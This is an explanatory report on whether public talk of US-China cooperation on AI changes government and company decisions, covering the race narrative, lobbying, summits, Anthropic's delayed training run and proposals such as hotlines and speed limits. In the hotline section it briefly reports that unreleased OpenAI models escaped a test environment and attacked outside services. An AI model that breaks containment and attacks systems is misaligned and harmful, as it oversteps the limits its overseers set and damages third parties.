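# Whether Making US-China Cooperation on AI More Salient Changes What Governments and AI Companies Do

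## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American politicians, executives and journalists often describe the two countries as being in a race, in which the first to build the most powerful systems will gain a lasting advantage. Some writers think this way of talking does harm. They argue that the two countries could also take joint steps against the dangers of AI, that public figures seldom discuss those steps, and that governments and companies would decide differently if they did.

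Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who later joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, made an early version of the argument in a post called *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* (2023). He was responding to *AI Safety Newsletter #19*, published in August 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. An item on the specialised chips that companies use to train AI systems originally said that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", including smuggling. Sourbut objected by email, then published the email with a commentary as the post. It closes by advising people with inside knowledge or influence to concentrate on collaborative possibilities, "the better to raise them to salience and generate common knowledge".

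Sourbut's complaint about the wording is mainly about who "China" refers to. The newsletter reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of a chip that Nvidia, an American company, designed to fall just below the US export limit. It also reported that vendors in China were reselling smuggled chips in small quantities at about twice the list price. These are firms and traders seeking a scarce product, and nothing in the account shows the Chinese government carrying out a plan. Firms also compete hardest with rivals for the same customers, so Google is more concerned about Microsoft's chip supply than Alibaba's. Sourbut concluded that the race, if there was one, was between companies based mainly in the United States and Britain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar conclusion. The Center for AI Safety accepted the criticism,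 and its newsletter now names Nvidia and the US government as separate actors.

The other half of Sourbut's argument is that us-against-them language damages readers' ability to reason and "tends to foreclose win-win outcomes". Readers who picture a contest between two teams will look for ways to win, and may never ask whether some outcome would suit both. Sourbut thinks such outcomes exist, because nobody can reliably control advanced AI and a government that used it as a weapon might well harm its own side too, much as with a biological weapon.

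One reader of the post objected that governments shape the industry through export controls and subsidies. Another argued that advanced AI might let its owner crush everyone else, and that each superpower has to assume it could. The disagreement depends on how quickly and completely either government could seize the AI staff, models and chips on its territory and turn them to destructive ends, a question Sourbut had already raised. If either could do so very quickly and completely, then "the US" and "China" are fair shorthand. The picture of governments as mostly passive is also out of date, since by November 2026 the two presidents were negotiating about AI in person.

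Sourbut said most of these remarks were weakly held, and cited no case in which prominent talk of cooperation had changed a decision. The claim about salience and common knowledge is therefore a conjecture, and testing it requires defining its terms first.

### The terms

The *race narrative* describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win decisively. This description can lead people to focus on who is ahead, even if both countries are doing well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote an example from President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They attribute much of the lobbying behind the narrative to the technology industry. The narrative's effects are a separate question from its origin and accuracy.

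A *cooperative option* is a specific joint or reciprocal step that both countries could take, such as setting up a hotline for AI incidents or agreeing to a verified limit on AI development. The option exists even if neither government has thought of it.

*Salience* is how readily an option comes to mind when someone makes a decision, as distinct from how good the option is. A shopper takes the cereal at eye level even though a better one sits on the bottom shelf. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing serves nobody's interest and that countries would do better to seek cooperation. That argument could change an official's mind about how good the options are. Salience matters for an official who already agrees but has never thought to put cooperation on the agenda. A public campaign usually both argues for cooperation and makes it more salient, so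 the two effects are hard to separate.

Salience can also involve what people expect of each other. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each goes to a place so obvious that it must be obvious to the other as well. Such expectations depend on what people know about each other's knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates with a classroom example. Every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. This is *mutual knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

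Like the silent students, officials in Washington and Beijing might both favour a safety measure while each side assumes the other would refuse it. Sourbut hopes that open discussion would do what the student's remark does. Game theorists have worked out this mechanism formally since the 1960s.

### From talk to decisions

The conjecture is true only if four things happen in sequence. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. It is a useful example because people have proposed it openly.

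Someone has to discuss the option of cooperating. Ahead of talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US and Chinese governments to begin discussing steps to moderate the speed of AI development. Such discussion is easy to observe and requires very little of the people involved.

Decision-makers then have to consider it, which might mean that an aide writes a memo, officials or executives discuss it, and someone assesses the drawbacks. Most of this happens in private. But after the presidents' Washington summit that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He had evidently thought about slowing down, but he seemed to be rejecting an American slowdown, which is a different option from a reciprocal one.

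Each side also has to expect the other to consider the option seriously. The same remarks are less encouraging on this point, because Trump went on to explain China's interest by saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". It can be common knowledge that an option exists without being common knowledge that both sides are willing to pursue it, since one of them may regard it as a trap.

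Finally, somebody has to make a different *costly decision* from the one they would have made without the talk of cooperation. A costly decision is one that gives up money, time or advantage, such as delaying a training run (the months of computation that produce a new AI model) or changing the rules on chip exports. Nobody directly observes what they would have done without the talk.

Talk could also make a race more likely. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability, but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Sourbut's hope and this fear both depend on talk about a rival changing what people do. That can't be taken for granted, because Rendall and colleagues also report that while talk of a race was at its height, Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200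 chips to China under certain conditions.

### Four rival hypotheses

Sourbut conjectures that *salience causes decisions*. Prominent discussion gets leaders to consider an option they had overlooked, or had assumed the other side would refuse, and some of them then act on it.

*Salience may instead only reflect decisions already made.* If governments agree on a hotline, and officials then give speeches about hotlines and journalists write about them, talk and action will rise together even though the action came first.

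A third possibility is that *salience has no effect because interests decide*. Leaders already know their options and choose by what they stand to gain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this to companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so learning that a rival is considering cooperation gives neither side a reason to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would dispute that these are the real payoffs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes such a result, in which every major player professes support for "responsible AI" while concrete constraints keep slipping. Interests may also shape what people say. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir and Scale AI, whose chief executives warned of losing to China, won defence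 contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

Another hypothesis is that *salience backfires*, because talk of restraint may look like weakness or a trick. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such suspicion can be reasonable, because a state that means to dominate its rivals once it has powerful AI gains by feigning restraint until then. Trump's remark about China wanting to stop American progress fits this hypothesis only loosely. A president who believes his country is well ahead might refuse to slow down whatever anyone had proposed, in which case interests would explain the refusal.

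The hypotheses part company over what an investigator should find:

| Hypothesis | Order of events | Private records | Effect of more talk while interests stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience causes decisions | Talk rises, then decisions change | Officials take up the option after the public discussion and cite the other side's likely interest | More cooperative decisions |
| Salience reflects decisions | The decision comes first, though its announcement may come later | The decision predates the talk | None |
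| Interests decide | Decisions follow changes in threat, cost or advantage | Officials knew the option all along and weighed it on its merits | None |
| Salience backfires | Talk rises, then positions harden | Officials read the proposal as a trap or a sign of weakness | Fewer cooperative decisions |

Evidence for the last column would settle most of the argument, but it is the hardest to get. An experiment can vary what participants hear about cooperation and hold everything else fixed, but the participants don't run countries. Historical cases involve real leaders, but we can't compare the Cold War with one in which nobody proposed arms control. Different hypotheses may also be right for different policies. Making cooperation more prominent might be enough to bring about a hotline, which requires little of either government, but make no difference to whether they limit AI training.

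### A dialogue, a statement and a delayed training run

Game theorists call statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody *cheap talk*. An actor can make such statements whether or not it intends to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. Observers might count several events of autumn 2026 as cooperation, but these differ a good deal in how much sacrifice they require.

At the September summit the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. This is decent evidence that cooperation has reached the agenda as an option, but poor evidence about decisions that require giving something up, since neither country gave up any capability by agreeing to talk. Patell and Guest still see value in diplomacy because sustained contact gives each side some noisy information about the other's intentions, can make shared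 interests salient, and provides a place to negotiate commitments that do require sacrifices.

A statement is more specific, so others can later compare it with what the speaker does. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Breaking a public promise can damage a leader's reputation, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. Patell and Guest doubt that this reason is strong here, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary if the country seems to benefit.

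The consequential decisions that week went against cooperation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the meeting. Bessent said that limits on chip sales would stay. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Counting statements would therefore suggest that relations on AI were warming, even though the export rules suggested the opposite. Sourbut's later review of the post has the same weakness of relying on statements. It offers as encouragement the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which the United States, China and many other countries affirmed that AI developers bear a strong responsibility for safety.

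A delayed training run is a different kind of event. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up something it wanted, and the salience hypothesis has to explain events of that kind.

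It is still weak evidence about the United States and China. Amodei gave security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) as the reasons for the delay, and did not make it conditional on anything China did. In the same essay, he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. One company's caution also doesn't reveal much about its government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2023 brief that AI companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered.

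The delay would also do little to reassure a suspicious rival. Patell and Guest classify costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Lost weeks are mostly a *sunk cost*, which the sender bears immediately, whatever it does afterwards. Patell and Guest argue that a state bent on domination would accept such costs too, if that kept its rivals calm while it pulled ahead. They rate *reducible costs* higher, where the sender puts up something valuable and recovers it only by keeping its promise. By that standard, a decision that requires a large sacrifice can be good evidence that behaviour changed and still do little to convince the other side.

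Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that a securities filing of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The November essay therefore cannot have caused the delay, which seems to support the view that talk follows decisions. But Amodei had first called for a slowdown in September, before the filing. That call may have contributed to the delay, or one private judgement may have led to both. To tell which, an outsider would need to know the day Anthropic decided on the delay and the reasons its managers gave one another at the time.

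## Where does the story of a US-China AI race come from, and how accurate is it?

Americans have talked about an AI race with China for almost a decade, and rich companies have paid to spread the idea. Prominent talk of pacing is much newer. So the history of the race narrative is a good place to look for evidence of whether talk about AI changes what governments do.

### How the narrative grew

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the plan as part of a wider economic strategy. Chinese leaders wanted new sources of growth, and state-led development had already worked for them in 5G mobile networks. They thought of AI as a set of applications, such as speech recognition and automated surveillance, and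 did not foresee systems like ChatGPT.

Many Americans read the plan as a challenge. Transformer reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race. Some analysts objected early. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

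The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the narrative official standing. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

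The controls also grew out of proposals by AI safety researchers, according to Paul Triolo, who opposes the controls. He writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the researchers wanted to control AI through the hardware it runs on because they feared that anyone might misuse AI. By his account, their concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022.

ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and officials began to describe much higher stakes. Some began to fear that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would arrive soon and give its owner a permanent advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that AI systems would then take over AI research and improve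 so fast that a lead of a few months could be decisive, since the leader could build weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent.

Aschenbrenner advised the United States to build a large lead and use part of it to improve safety. Once China could see that it would lose, he argued, the United States should offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. His version of the race narrative, which is the best known, therefore includes cooperation, but only after the United States is clearly winning.

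The Trump administration kept describing AI as a race but changed what counts as winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on the cover and opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the plan for treating the competition as having a single winner. But several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning in terms of market share, as the world running on American technology.

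### What companies gained from it

In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to charm the Chinese government.

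Others used the narrative to ask for money. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors such as Scale AI told Congress that China was outspending the United States. Such warnings may have helped Scale AI and Palantir win defence contracts, though the Pentagon would probably have wanted more AI even without a Chinese rival.

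In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, funded a website with the message that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated reason was that it regulated models according to their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

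OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. OpenAI asked for faster data centre construction, more use of AI in government, and looser copyright rules on training data. It would have had commercial reasons to want all of these even if China had no AI industry. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

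Some of these executives may well have believed what they said. We can't tell from the lobbying record, because they would have made the same requests either way. The record does show that companies expected the argument to persuade officials and spent money making it.

### Did the narrative move policy?

An episode in May 2026 comes close to a direct test. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and officials responded by drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*), and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI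 executive order*).

On May 21, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, who had left his post in March, had phoned Trump that morning, and Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had made similar calls.

Trump gave the race as his reason on the day he made the decision, and outsiders rarely get such direct evidence. But one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have listened to three powerful businessmen whatever argument they used. The White House then released a version of the order on June 2. A later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), puts its early-access period at up to 30 days. The argument about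 China may have delayed and weakened the order, but did not stop it.

The race argument has failed in other cases too. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that it never became law. California later enacted a milder safety law, SB 53.

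Chip policy is the best evidence that the race narrative does not determine decisions. The race was used to justify keeping advanced chips from China under Biden, then selling them under Trump. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how, by October 2025, the administration had decided to resume sales of a chip it had banned in April.

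David Sacks opposed AI safety regulation and supported selling advanced chips to China. Scott Alexander finds these priorities hard to explain if the aim is to beat China. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and their likely successors perhaps another 1 percent. If the United States starts with ten times China's computing power, a 2 percent added cost would still let it train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. Selling advanced chips to China could shrink the US computing advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about twice.

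Alexander's figures are rough, and David Sacks offers the counterargument that China will try less hard to build its own chips if it can buy American ones. But if the same goal can justify both selling chips and banning them, the choice between the two must depend on something else. This supports the hypothesis that it depends on interests.

The timing sometimes supports the hypothesis that talk follows decisions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, but R1 is very unlikely to have caused a decision made on the day it came out.

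The 2022 controls fit the salience hypothesis better, since the commission's warnings came first. But Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces much of the work on the controls to a few people who had studied the subject at places such as CSET before taking government jobs. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the commission. The administration may have acted because it hired people who were already convinced, and if so, making the race more prominent to everyone else added little.

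The narrative may have more influence over what people can safely propose. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A politician who saw that might well keep a similar idea private. Cooperation would then become less salient, even if nobody had argued that it was a bad idea. But praising cooperation wouldn't necessarily have an equally strong opposite effect, because no defence contractor stands to win a contract from it. A later section covers surveys that vary how people hear about AI policy, which can test this more cleanly than the lobbying record can.

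### Can talk of a race start one?

Within months of the Chinese plan, two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. These dangers include developers cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their point and argues that the race narrative makes precautions and dialogue less likely even if there is no actual race.

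They worry that race talk can be self-fulfilling. Suppose American officials announce a race for dominance that China has not entered. Chinese officials conclude that the United States means to dominate them, so they spend more on AI and restrict it less. American officials then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. The two countries end up in a race even though each responded sensibly to what it saw.

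There is a little evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese decisions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America (and a different person from David Sacks), was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, relayed by a critic of the race narrative, but if it is accurate, an American statement weakened one side of a debate in China.

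Nobody has shown that the sentence changed a Chinese policy. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance that called for international solidarity. Singer and Sheehan attribute the main changes in Chinese AI policy to how technologically strong the leadership felt and how the economy was doing. The leadership loosened its rules after ChatGPT showed how far behind Chinese companies were. Alexander writes that China accelerated its own chip development after the export controls. In both cases China was responding to something Americans had built or done, and it might have responded the same way if no American had spoken of a race.

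The American reaction to China's 2017 AI plan is a clearer example of one government's words changing what people in the other country believe. The plan publicly stated China's ambitions, and it alarmed Americans long before China had a model to rival theirs. It is harder to establish whether such statements also change major decisions.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, avoiding race talk would achieve nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. China's current behavior is relevant to this dispute, but it can't settle how China would respond to a different American policy.

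### Three competitions under one name

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further than the 2018 paper. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article supports this conclusion, but its author based it on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it should not count as independent evidence. His claim is about that particular race, not about competition in general. Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China in 2025, he accepted that the two countries will inevitably compete in AI.

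**Commercial competition** is real and close. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. He calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind and the best American one was about six months behind. Chinese open models have also affected American companies' decisions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite OpenAI's shift towards releasing open models of its own.

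The race narrative is wrong, though, to suggest that only the country that finishes first benefits. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the pursuit of economic advantage in AI to a race to secure oil rather than a race to build nuclear weapons. A country that comes second in a race for oil still has oil it can use. Much of China's official effort goes into getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and this can succeed even if American models remain better.

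**Military competition** is also real, but there is too little public evidence to say who is winning. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military. Even if he is right, armed forces can use civilian models. For example, a model that finds software flaws for repair can also find flaws in an enemy's software.

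There is probably no single military race either. Alexander thinks China might do well in drones and robots by combining somewhat weaker AI models with its strength in manufacturing. If so, which country is ahead in military AI would depend on the weapon.

The claim that the US and China are in **a race to superintelligence** is the most dramatic part of the narrative and has the weakest evidence. The Chinese government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a project would require the government to gather the country's computing power in one place, which it has not done.

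The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive made it the company's primary objective. This is evidence against any claim that the race is entirely an American invention. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

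China's shortage of computing power is even larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

This shortage makes China's behaviour harder to interpret. Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the lack of a national AGI project as evidence that China isn't racing. A supporter of export controls could reply that the shortage is preventing China from racing. In a debate that IT Brief New Zealand reported, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, and that bans on advanced chips were. A better test would come if chips became plentiful in China. It would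 count against Ó hÉigeartaigh's account if the government then gave most of them to a few laboratories pursuing AGI, and support it if the government spread them among manufacturers and hospitals.

The three-month gap complicates both sides' arguments. Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power should give a lead of one to two years, so Chinese companies are much closer behind than their chips would suggest. A company can follow closely without trying to overtake, for instance by learning from what American companies release. But if the leaders are only three months ahead, a six-week delay like Anthropic's uses up half their lead. The true lead is probably longer, because the comparison covers only models on public sale and so leaves out Mythos, to which Anthropic chose to restrict access.

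American officials can also argue that a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not China is seeking one. Members of the Biden administration feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Someone could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about Chinese policy and still not want a government that censors and watches its citizens to have the most powerful AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But the officials' argument supports trying to build AGI first only if the winner can control it, which Sourbut doubts.

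The race to superintelligence is therefore mostly between American companies, with a few Chinese companies following on far less computing power. This could change without any advance in technology. In slides from a 2019 talk, posted online by the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what would happen once AGI seemed imminent and an unassailable lead seemed achievable, and added, "Beliefs matter". If leaders in either country believed that second place meant permanent defeat, they would have a reason to race even if they were wrong.

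## What could the United States and China agree on?

A government that fears permanent defeat might still prefer a joint limit to a race, if someone proposed one it could accept. Proposals range from a shared glossary to a halt on building superintelligence. The more each side would give up, the more *verification* a proposal needs, meaning ways for one side to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

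### Talks, a glossary and a hotline

The least demanding option is for experts from both governments to meet regularly and agree on what their terms mean. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter about China, drafted *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* with an AI model. It suggests a permanent dialogue that would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and whose work would include developing shared terminology. The Center for American Progress would have the two governments go further and define a "genuine security threat" from AI, one serious enough to make them slow development in future.

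A shared glossary doesn't need verification. If one side listens and shares nothing, the other has lost little and can stop talking. Talks like these are more likely to fail because one side sends the wrong people. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

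A hotline for AI incidents is a slightly bigger commitment, because governments would have to use it to admit embarrassing failures. The Center for American Progress calls its version an "AI red phone". According to the Washington think tank IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. If similar models had attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might have suspected a deliberate American operation, and a prompt call could have stopped them from retaliating.

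But they could not have checked the explanation during the call, and a government that had attacked on purpose could also say it was an accident. Investigators might later find traces on the hospital's computers that contradicted the story. A government that lied would then have trouble getting anyone to believe its next call, even a true one.

### Sharing tests and stopping criminals

MacCarthy and Schonander also propose that the two governments explain how they test models before release. The tests would cover whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether its mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of *parallel* steps from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt whatever it finds useful, without making its own safety measures conditional on the other's.

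If the United States and China take parallel steps without an agreement, neither makes a promise it could break. A government could keep its best methods secret, but the other would be no worse off than before. However, parallel steps only get each country to do what it would be willing to do alone, so they don't help if both would like to slow down but neither will do so without the other.

Joint action against criminals and terrorists looks like an easy next step, since they threaten both countries. After the presidents met in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Bishop would add AI-enabled crime and engineered organisms to the agenda. The governments could warn each other about particular groups and require companies to protect their models from theft.

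Agreement is difficult because almost all Chinese models are open, and people can remove an open model's safeguards without the developer knowing. Chinese companies release models this way to spread them widely. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold China back.

Open models are easy to check because American testers can download one and find out whether it will help someone make a weapon. Chinese testers cannot do the same with Anthropic's Mythos, because Anthropic gave no Chinese institutions access and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request. A government could also cheat on an agreement by tolerating hackers who attack only the other country. The victim might trace the attacks to China or the United States without being able to show that officials knew about them.

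### Human control of weapons

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen statement of November 2026 extended the idea to other military decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 declaration as a parallel step, one that each government already thought was a good idea for its own reasons, so the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it.

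Verification would be very hard, because a missile base looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer program gives the orders. But a government would gain little by cheating. It might respond slightly faster, at the risk of its own software starting a nuclear war.

Other weapons are a harder case. A drone that has to wait for a human operator may lose to one that does not, and may be useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Commanders on both sides would be tempted to cheat and would suspect each other of cheating.

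### Amodei's four levels

Limits on *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors, would cost companies much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this process has already begun and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each leading company, then getting companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The last step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China, this coordination has four levels:

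1. Both countries ban the use of AI to help make biological weapons.
2. They require developers to test powerful models before release for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks.
3. They agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that improve their successors.
4. They pause development completely.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) describes the first two levels as narrow agreements to start with. Either government could partly check compliance with the first level by testing the other country's public models, but this would not reveal a secret weapons programme that used a private model. For the second level, someone would have to confirm that companies had run the tests and reported the results honestly. A company that cheated could still use a dangerous model internally.

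Amodei's precedent for the speed limit is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Aditya Sinha, a policy commentator, objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast AI improves itself. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Sinha adds that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only the nuclear tests that countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones.

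Amodei's evaluators could avoid this problem because they would work inside the companies, with badges, laptops and access to most of what internal risk teams see. Anthropic has committed to accepting them. But a speed limit with China would also require evaluators in Chinese laboratories, and both governments would have to trust them. Evaluators who can see how fast a laboratory is improving its models can probably also see how it does it, which is what a rival most wants to know.

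The two governments would also have to decide what the limit measures. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has no agreed standard for paced development. The term could refer to what models can do, how much computing power companies use, or how they divide their resources between running current models and building new ones. They also describe the science of verification as at an early stage.

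IFP suggests a conditional rule. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Until then it would lose nothing, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. To make such rules checkable, IFP wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data centre and use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

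ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited its companies' computing power or methods. If that's right, the United States could for a while tolerate China secretly carrying on after both agreed to slow down. But if automated research makes progress much faster, a few months of undetected cheating could be enough to overtake the other side.

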